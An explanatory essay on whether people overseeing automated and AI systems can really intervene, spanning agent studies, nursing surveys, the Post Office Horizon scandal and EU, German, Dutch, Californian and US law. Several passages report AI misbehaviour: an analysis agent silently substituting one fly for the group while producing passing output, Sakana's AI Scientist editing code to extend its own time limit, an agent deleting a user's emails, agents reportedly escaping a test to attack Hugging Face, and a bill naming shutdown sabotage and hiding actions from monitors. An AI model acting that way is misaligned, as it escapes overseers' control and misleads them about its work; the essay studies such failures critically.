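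Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and control and intervention correspond to causal power. Passi and Singh think that successful intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. But in the systems they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. It is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to explain clearly what an agent has just done.

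One of the lab's tests shows how a failure can escape notice. The researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and they asked an agent to compare how fast the flies moved with and without the light. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the correct ones to pass. The team discovered that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group only when they went through its steps.

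Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, so the group average is 10. An agent that measures only the middle fly also reports 10, and a reader can't tell from the result that it skipped the other two. If it measures only the slowest fly next time, it will report 4, less than half the true average.

Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. In the fly test, someone watching the screen would have had no obvious reason to press anything, because the code ran and the output looked fine.

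This seems right, although the button isn't a pseudo-option here. Pressing it would stop the run, so the user has causal power but lacks a reason to use it. Summer Yue had the opposite problem, because she could see her OpenClaw agent deleting her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. A clearer display wouldn't have helped her, and the biologists would gain nothing from a faster button. A user who doesn't know that anything is wrong can still get some benefit from a pause button by stopping the agent after every stage to check its work, but that uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

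Reading everything an agent records isn't much of a solution either. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The lead researcher in the lab, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, relied on a much smaller signal. For a task about walking flies, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which he could check at a glance. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if both lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot doesn't reveal every error, though. If the agent mixes up two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, every label shifts by a single frame and the plot still looks plausible.

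Limits set in advance can make up for some of what a person misses, provided the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, which tried to edit the code to give itself more time when its experiments exceeded their time limit.

We can't tell from the fieldwork how often agents make such mistakes, because the lab was testing agents on purpose, with people who knew the right method and had time to look for errors. An ordinary office would probably have accepted the result from the single fly.

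### What twelve graders wanted to change

One way to improve poor controls is to ask the people who would use them to design better ones. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) did this for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, in workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had all graded students' work before. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

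Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this hopeless and began checking only selected answers, for instance those with full marks or none, unusual ones, or those of students about to fail. How they felt about changing a mark depended on whether they were raising or lowering it. A participant who looked for overgenerous marks felt bad about taking points away, whereas one who tried to save students from failing because of an AI error had a more positive experience. An operator who can correct errors in both directions may therefore be happy to do so in only one.

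The groups then drew their ideal interface on paper. Two deliberately left out the choice to accept or reject each answer and included only one button to finish the whole task. In Baum and Laux's terms, this turns the overseer from a gate into a switch, because the AI's mark stands unless somebody changes it. The design saves a lot of clicking, but an answer nobody opened looks the same afterwards as one somebody checked.

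The most useful idea for causal power is in an example from Faas and colleagues, where the overseer adjusts the grading scheme or has the AI grade the tests again, and immediately sees how the overall results change. If 30 students each lost a point because of a badly worded rule, the overseer can make one correction instead of 30 overrides. The display also shows whether the correction took effect, so the overseer would notice if the software had discarded it.

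Nobody has tested whether an interface that met these wishes would lead to fairer marks, and some of the wishes might even hinder fair marking. One group wanted a penguin that dances when a student gives a good answer, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a human-like AI could make overseers more biased.

### Nurses who can't change the score

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, asked more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024 what they could do about automated assessments. In facilities where devices use images or sound to assess things like wounds and pain, 29% of nurses said they couldn't change the results. Where software predicts how patients will fare or when they should go home, 40% said they couldn't change the score.

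Both percentages apply only to nurses in facilities that use the technology in question. But National Nurses United's *Risky Business* gives the 29% without this restriction, and Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) applies both figures to "respondents" in general.

How much it matters that a nurse can't change a score depends on what the score is used for. Suppose the software rates a patient's pain at 2 and the patient says it is an 8. A nurse who can't edit the 2 may still be able to call a doctor and get the patient a painkiller. A staffing score is more of a problem. If the software underestimates how much care a whole ward needs, the next shift may have too few nurses, however skilled they are. Half of the respondents said their employer uses software to estimate how ill patients are and how many hours of nursing they will need, and 69% of those nurses said that its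 estimates didn't match their own.

Some scores should probably stay locked, because if everyone can overwrite a prediction, the hospital can no longer check how good the predictions were. But the nurse could enter her own judgement next to the score, and the hospital could use that judgement when it plans the shift.

Healthcare Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California need a doctor's approval to question the results of a model that predicts sepsis. How much power this leaves the nurses depends on how quickly doctors respond and how often they agree, but the report doesn't include either figure.

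The union isn't a neutral source. It called for an immediate pause on AI in health care in the press release that announced the results, and Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes its campaign against the technology. All the respondents were members, and those angry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Some may also have overlooked a control that exists, like the smoker Fanny, who didn't know her own strength. Comparing the nurses' answers with the settings in their hospitals would show how common this is. But a control that a working nurse can't find won't help her patient, so the answers would matter even if some were technically mistaken.

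A newer survey covers whether nurses feel safe using the controls they have. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38% felt safe overriding the AI, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by seven percentage points, even if the sample was random.

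A third of the nurses also said they had become less willing to report a near miss. A hospital may learn that a tool is faulty only because somebody reports an error that almost hurt a patient. If people stop reporting these errors, the tool will look better than it is, and nobody will ask the provider to repair it.

### Reporting a fault to the provider

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse called Susan who turns up for a shift she had asked not to work. An AI system had scheduled her, and she had spent the whole week looking for someone on the staff who could override it. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story isn't evidence of how common this is. It does illustrate that escalating a complaint changes nothing until the complaint reaches someone with the power to act on it.

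An operator can often act without the provider. A manager can change a rota by hand, and a clinical lead can switch off a tool. But if the fault lies in something the deployer can't alter, such as the model itself, a lasting repair requires escalating to the provider. The hospital whose tool misses small bleeds on scans from a new scanner is in this position.

The provider may also have to pass the problem on. HubSpot Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, so a company that reports a strange decision by its Breeze agent may learn that the cause lies with OpenAI, with which it has no contract for the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe such agents as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business customer can see or fully control the other's part.

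For escalation to give an operator any real influence, at least five things have to be in place:

- A channel that the operator knows about and that accepts this kind of problem. Of the 30 agents in the index, 18 have programmes for reporting security flaws, but those may not be the right place to report that an admissions tool marks down foreign applicants.
- A recipient with the power to act. A support worker who can only reset passwords has to be able to pass the report to someone who can change the model.
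- A deadline, both for a first answer and for a decision. Without one, the provider can leave the report open forever without ever rejecting it.
- Feedback to the person who reported the fault. Otherwise they can't tell whether the repair worked, and they may not bother next time.
- An interim measure that limits the harm in the meantime, such as suspending the tool or going back to manual work.

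The interim measure can matter more than the repair. Suppose the tool misreads two of its 100 daily scans because of the new scanner, and the provider needs 90 days to fix the problem. By then the tool will have produced 180 wrong results, some of which tired radiologists will miss. If the clinical lead suspends the tool for that scanner after three days, it will have produced six. The hospital can make this decision itself, so its patients don't have to depend on how fast the provider works.

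The remaining conditions depend largely on the contract. Passi and Singh advise that, before adopting an agent, deployers insist on access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent review, so that they don't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after an incident. They also want each organisation to decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand a rerun. EU law requires deployers to tell providers about certain risks, but this doesn't ensure that anybody reads the reports. Even a willing recipient can fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did when they received too many requests for help from cars at once.

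### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office had two helplines for people who thought its computer system was wrong, but they didn't prevent one of the worst miscarriages of justice in the country's history. From 1999 it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from a company that is now part of Fujitsu. Horizon automatically calculated how much money each branch should have, though it isn't AI. Subpostmasters, who were self-employed and ran their branches under contract, generally had to make up any shortfall themselves. More than 900 people faced prosecution over shortfalls, and some went to prison.

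Much of the technical detail comes from the High Court's 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, under the retired judge Wyn Williams, has since heard from many of the people involved.

When Horizon showed a shortfall, subpostmasters could recount the cash and correct any mistyped sale they found, but they couldn't dispute the total on screen. At the end of each accounting period, they could either make up the shortfall themselves or, for larger sums, choose to "settle centrally", which moved the amount to an account with the Post Office. To dispute the figure, they had to phone a helpline, and if they didn't, the Post Office treated the amount as a debt. Until the Post Office abolished the option in 2005, they could sometimes hold a disputed sum in a suspense account while somebody looked into it.

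The only other way to make the accounts balance was to declare more cash than the branch held. Some subpostmasters did so because they were desperate to keep their branches open. This changed the figure on the screen but left the shortfall in place, and it gave the Post Office grounds to prosecute them for false accounting.

The Post Office ran one helpline and Fujitsu the other. Lee Castleton, who had a branch in Bridlington, called for help 91 times in 2004 as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him for the money and won, and legal costs of about £321,000 drove him into bankruptcy. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, has said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. Many subpostmasters said helpline staff told them nobody else had this problem.

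Some reports reached Fujitsu's engineers, who kept a log of known errors that subpostmasters couldn't see. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, went back to 2000, and Fujitsu didn't fix it until 2006. Each subpostmaster saw an unexplained shortfall at one branch, and hardly anyone outside Fujitsu could notice that the branches had something in common.

Fujitsu staff also had far more power over branch accounts than the subpostmasters who had to answer for them. They could insert, change and delete transactions remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible, until the High Court found that it was. In 2010, after a fault had affected about 60 branches, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed correcting the figures remotely. The notes of their meeting mention the risk of questions about "tampering" and the moral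 implications of changing a branch's data without telling the branch.

Remote access can be justified, because a supplier can hardly repair a fault without it, but the subpostmasters needed to see each change and be able to contest it. As it was, a subpostmaster searching the branch's records for the cause of a shortfall could be looking at entries somebody else had made.

A "dispute" button would have helped to create a record, but it wouldn't have solved the problem, because the disputes would have gone to an organisation that didn't want to hear them. In the first volume of his final report (2025), Williams found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". If the recipient of a report has already decided that the system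 is right, their power to act doesn't help the operator who sent it.

Nobody can say how many of the shortfalls came from software faults, since people also make ordinary mistakes and some may have stolen money. Even without knowing this, the Post Office could have waited to collect disputed sums or prosecute anyone over them until someone independent had examined Fujitsu's data.

### What happens to reports about medical AI

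Medical devices have a much more formal reporting channel. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors, nurses and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database, which several teams have searched for reports about devices that use AI.

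In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 on devices that use machine learning. Most of the problems (82%) involved the data that went into the device, such as poor images. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. A patient came to harm in 16% of the reports. Another 4%, or about 11 reports, described near misses in which an intervention prevented harm.

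Only those 11 reports directly document a successful intervention. As with accident investigations, most successes probably go unrecorded. A radiologist who corrects a missed bleed has little reason to report it, even though the provider could learn a lot from the report.

The reports that do arrive often contain too little information for an engineer at the provider to repair a model. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third, didn't include enough information to tell.

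Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked at the whole market in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They found fewer than 1,000 reports on more than 800 devices over 14 years, and most of the reports were about a handful of products. A device without reports may be very safe, or its users may not report its mistakes. As with a low override rate, we can't tell which from the count alone.

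A hospital could fill part of this gap itself. If the radiologists' software recorded each time they contradicted the tool, along with the scanner and the type of bleed, the clinical lead would see within weeks that the corrections cluster around the new machine. She could suspend the tool for that scanner the same day and send the provider a list of cases, which is much harder to dismiss than one radiologist's suspicion.

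## Laws and court rulings: how a power to override is tested

A clinical lead who suspends a faulty tool and sends the provider a list of cases is being sensible. If the tool counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the law will eventually require her hospital to do both. Legislators have begun to specify what power an overseer must have, and judges have had to decide whether a person who supposedly made a decision really did.

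### The controls that a provider must supply

The AI Act deals with the overseer's power in two places. Article 14 concerns the system that the provider delivers, and Article 26 concerns the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do. Three of them are about understanding the system and staying alert to automation bias. The other two are about power:

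- Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the admissions tool, point (d) means an officer can replace a score or ignore it, and point (e) could mean she can switch the tool off while the committee reads the files itself. Point (e)'s reference to a safe state matters more for machines, since a stop that drops a raised load on somebody wouldn't meet it.

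All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues conclude that not every system will need every measure, so someone has to decide case by case which apply. The provider of the admissions tool might argue that the tool doesn't need a stop button because the committee can ignore the scores, which seems reasonable. It might also argue that it is acceptable for a correction to take a day to reach the committee. That delay would be fine in January, but not on the day the university fills its last places. The article doesn't specify how quickly an override must take effect or how often it must work.

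The first paragraph of Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, and Sterz and colleagues read this as a minimum that the chosen measures must reach. A button that has no effect on the system can't be a proportionate measure, because it doesn't reduce any risk.

The article is less clear about cases where the provider's control works but something else cancels its effect. Point (d) is about the system's output, so if the university's own software discards a correction that the tool has saved, the provider can say that its tool did everything the article requires. The officer still cannot change the result, but the university is then at fault.

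A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it, so either person can block action by not confirming the match. The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do some of its worst damage there.

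### What the deployer must add

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Sterz and colleagues note that the Commission's original proposal mentioned authority only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties.

The article doesn't define authority, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. In the benefits office where a manager reverses 95% of the clerks' overrides, the clerks still have formal authority to override, and the office could cite their job descriptions as proof. Whether that satisfies the article probably depends on whether a court looks at what the clerks are allowed to enter or at what happens to the claimants.

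Article 26 also comes close to imposing a duty to escalate. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first.

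The deployer needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so the hospital doesn't have to prove that the new scanner confuses the tool before it acts. The report also goes to a public authority with powers of its own, whereas the subpostmasters' helpline calls did not. But the duty falls on the organisation, so a radiologist who notices the missed bleeds still has to convince somebody who can suspend the tool. The article doesn't require the hospital to give her a way of reaching that person.

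Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an applicant learns a year later that the tool marked her down unfairly, the logs may already have been deleted.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for the systems covered by Annex I. Annex III includes university admissions, hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

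The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. It had asked for them in 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed their first deadline in April 2025. One of the draft standards deals with human oversight, logging and transparency. The Act also instructs the Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply Article 14. The EU's own institutions can already use their privacy regulator's checklist on human intervention, but it doesn't bind a hospital or a university.

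Once a standard is finished, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption that its system complies, but Sterz and colleagues point out that courts will still have to examine whether the oversight in a particular case is effective. They also worry that the standards bodies have so little guidance that they could produce standards that fail when challenged in court.

### How the Act fits the four conditions

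Sterz and colleagues compare the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 with their own conditions for effective oversight. The table summarises the result.

| Provision | What the overseer gets | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
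| 14(4)(c) | Correct interpretation of the output | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | Override, reversal or non-use | Causal power and self-control |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervention or stop | Causal power and self-control |
| 26(2) | Competence, training, authority, support | Epistemic access and causal power |

The Act barely addresses whether overseers have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that its heavy fines encourage people to comply, but companies pay those fines, so a prejudiced admissions officer risks little personally.

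The mapping seems to slightly overstate how well points (d) and (e) support self-control. These points give overseers a way to intervene if they decide to, which is causal power. They do much less to keep overseers alert, and a bored overseer may fall asleep even if the provider has installed a perfect stop button.

The criticisms are more convincing. Sterz and colleagues call the five points a loose collection without much structure. The requirements range from a stop button, which is very concrete, to a proper understanding of the system's limits, which could mean almost anything. The list gives automation bias its own point but omits many other biases, as well as exhaustion and motivation. It also covers the system's output but not its input. For example, a radiologist who doesn't know that the images come from a new scanner may interpret the tool's output correctly and still have no reason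 to distrust it.

The four conditions are meant to organise the requirements, and a judge could use them that way but would still have to decide how much power is enough. It would help to assess each condition separately, since a provider might otherwise use a very good training course to hide the fact that its override is useless.

### When does a human decision count as one?

Courts have more experience with an older rule, Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing somebody a loan can be such a decision. One exception is when the person has explicitly agreed, but the company must then at least let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

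The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have someone click "approve" on every decision and claim that a human made it. The EU's data protection regulators tried to close it in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

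The first half of this test is close to causal power and the second half to epistemic access. The test also uses the right criterion, which is whether the person can change the decision. A clerk whose refusals go to a colleague for approval doesn't have that authority, however carefully she reads the files.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act call for different human roles. Article 22 is widely read as requiring a gate, meaning a person who must contribute to every decision, whereas Article 14 requires a switch, meaning a person who can correct the system. A company can therefore satisfy one without the other. For example, a bank might meet Article 22 by having an employee carefully decide every loan, while nobody checks whether its scoring system treats a whole neighbourhood unfairly.

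### A score that decides

Sometimes the automated and human parts of a decision belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused one applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

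The EU Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads a bank to refuse the loan.

Part of the reasoning was that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

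The Court's ruling depended on how strongly the score shaped the outcome, even though a bank employee formally made the decision and may have had every right to grant the loan. This test is similar to comparing what happens to the same applicant with a good score and with a bad one.

The Court didn't set a percentage, though, and a high rate of agreement with the score is ambiguous, as it was in Catalonia's prisons. The bank's staff may be copying the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same conclusion.

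### Uber's reviewers

The clearest test of a supposed human decision is a court case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Three drivers from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal sued Uber after it accused them of fraud and deactivated the accounts they needed to work as Uber drivers.

Uber's software had flagged the drivers. According to Uber, staff on a specialist risk team then looked at the cases, and two team members had to agree before the company deactivated a driver. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found that the deactivation decisions weren't solely automated.

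The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. It applied the regulators' test and found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers in person before deactivating them, and the company hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

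Requiring two people to agree can be a strong safeguard, because either of them can save the driver's account. But the second reviewer adds little if both see only the software's warning and neither hears the driver's explanation. For example, if a driver cancels many trips because his phone keeps losing its connection, the data will look like fraud to both reviewers.

Uber had to prove that its reviewers' involvement was meaningful, and the court found that it hadn't. The judgment leaves open whether the reviewers were free to reject any flag. Uber could have supported its case with figures on how many flags they rejected, how long they spent on each and what happened to the driver afterwards. The court also didn't decide whether the drivers had committed fraud.

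### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has written a test of this kind into its rules. The new regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part about those decisions, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A significant decision is one with important consequences for a person's life, opportunities or access to essential services.

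The rules apply if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a law firm's summary, quotes three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
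- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A business must meet all three conditions. A clerk who approves four hundred recommendations a day without reading them fails the second, even if her boss would let her refuse every one. An experienced clerk who studies each file but must follow the score fails the third. That condition is more precise than the AI Act's "authority" because it specifies what the authority must cover.

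An earlier version, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That scope was close to the SCHUFA ruling's. Many commenters objected that the definition could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and the governor urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency then removed tools that merely assist a person from the definition.

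The complaint about spreadsheets was fair, but the narrower rule may exclude tools that people rarely overrule. Suppose a landlord's agent reads every application and is free to accept anyone, but sees a tool's score first and nearly always agrees with it. The draft would have covered the tool, but the final rules probably count the agent as human involvement, so the duties don't apply.

California's rules and Article 22 both give companies a reason to appoint a human reviewer, because neither applies when a human makes the decision. The most convenient reviewer for a company would be an inexpensive one whose authority exists only in a policy document. How well the rules work will therefore depend on whether regulators check what reviewers actually change.

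### Protecting people who override

Somebody with full authority to change a decision may still be afraid to use it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, addresses this by protecting the staff who oversee a platform's automated systems from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. It also requires platforms to have enough of these staff, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions.

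The AI Act's list of duties for deployers has no such clause. One would have suited the case managers at naviHealth, who described pressure to stick to an algorithm's predictions, but the directive doesn't cover an American insurer's staff. Besides taxis and food deliveries, the directive covers cleaning, health and care work, and translation, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

The directive would also change cases like the one in Amsterdam, because it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

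But protecting reviewers from punishment doesn't ensure that their overrides have any effect. A platform could leave reviewers unpunished for reinstating drivers, then have a second system suspend the same drivers again the next morning. The directive partly addresses this by requiring that a human take the decision, but a court would still have to establish whether the human's decision determined the outcome.

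Most platform workers can't rely on these rules yet. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has passed such a law. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had finished by late November and eight, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft. Two days after the deadline, the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444, 2026) listed four countries that had met it: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

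The Commission can now start proceedings against the other governments, and these may end in fines. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, on whistle-blowers.

The four rules about the reviewer compare as follows.

| | What the person must know | What authority they need | Protection if they override | Status in December 2026 |
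|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Enough to be competent, using all relevant data | To change the decision | Not covered | In use |
| California | How to interpret the output, plus other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Not part of the definition | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Whatever competence and training the role needs | "Necessary" authority | Only "necessary support" | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
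| Platform Work Directive | Whatever competence and training the role needs | Includes overriding | Yes | Four countries met the deadline |

### A shutdown on government orders

These rules cover single decisions, or a single organisation's use of a system. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is about stopping the most powerful AI systems altogether. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

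It would apply to systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. These incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

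Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that officials would have no direct access to its servers. The Secretary's power is therefore a form of escalation, and it would work only as well as the company's own controls.

In other respects the bill resembles good emergency-stop design. It allows graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, so officials don't have to choose between a total shutdown and doing nothing. They must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

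Once the company confirms that it has carried out an order, officials must verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. But the bill is weak on testing, because it doesn't expressly require anyone to try out the shutdown before the first emergency. A company might believe in good faith that it can stop its model everywhere, then discover during the incident that a business partner runs a copy on other servers. The Secretary could still add a test, because the bill leaves the detailed rules to the department.

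The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, although politicians have linked the two. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and that the attack began inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. One could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents left their environment. The attack can't have been the original reason for the bill, because the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

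A company would also have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, so it could have waited until 4 August to report it. That was more than three weeks after the attack began, too late for an order to stop it.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. As of 26 November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill doesn't pass by then, someone will have to introduce it again.

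### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Some critics think laws of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they fail to spot bad outputs and often override good ones. He argues that requiring oversight then legitimises a flawed system, because the agency can buy a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, point to the human who checks it, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

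Like other researchers, Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often buy an AI system because it is supposed to decide better than people, and then put those same people in charge of catching its mistakes.

The economist Johannes Walter says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks over it.

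Under Article 22 of the GDPR, if a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, the applicant may have a right to challenge the decision and have a person review it. If an employee confirms the refusal, the decision may no longer count as solely automated, in which case the applicant loses that right. If the employee had no real influence on the decision, involving them has left the applicant worse off.

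The reply is that this is an argument against *ineffective* oversight. Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting human oversight altogether because some of it fails, and against writing "effective oversight" into law without defining it. Under a demanding test, the bank couldn't use a powerless employee as cover. In the Amsterdam judgment, for example, Uber's use of human reviewers didn't protect it from Article 22. People also aren't always as bad at oversight as Green's argument suggests. The call workers in Allegheny County noticed some of the wrong scores.

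This reply works only if somebody applies the test and can rule that a system fails it. In Amsterdam, getting such a ruling took a lawsuit, an appeal and more than two years, during which the drivers had to earn their money elsewhere. Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance before sale, so the company that profits from a system will usually be the first to judge whether its users can oversee it.

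Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it before relying on that oversight. This would be slow and expensive, and may not be worth the trouble for a low-risk tool. But when a system sends people to prison or takes away their income, it is hard to see why the evidence should come later. Agencies could use the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose to decide what to measure.

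### Proving that the power exists

A law can set out what power an overseer should have, and a court can rule on whether one company proved that its staff had it. But somebody has to examine the system in use to find out whether a particular officer's correction will reach the committee, and many organisations don't seem ready to do that. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about authority under Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart may show that the officer reports to the head of admissions, but not what the software does with her corrections.

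Records of overrides are better, but they may not show whether the person could still intervene. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) imagines a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that she did so. Fewer hospitals could show what she saw on her screen or whether she could still intervene at that moment. Another participant, Royce Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct such facts afterwards unless the system captured them at the time. These are private individuals' opinions, and Phiri promotes her own record-keeping framework, but the practical point is right.

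Two timestamps in the log would often be enough to show whether the officer's correction could have affected the decision. If she saved it at 14:03 and the committee's list went out at 14:00, she had the legal authority to change the score, but her correction came too late to affect the list.
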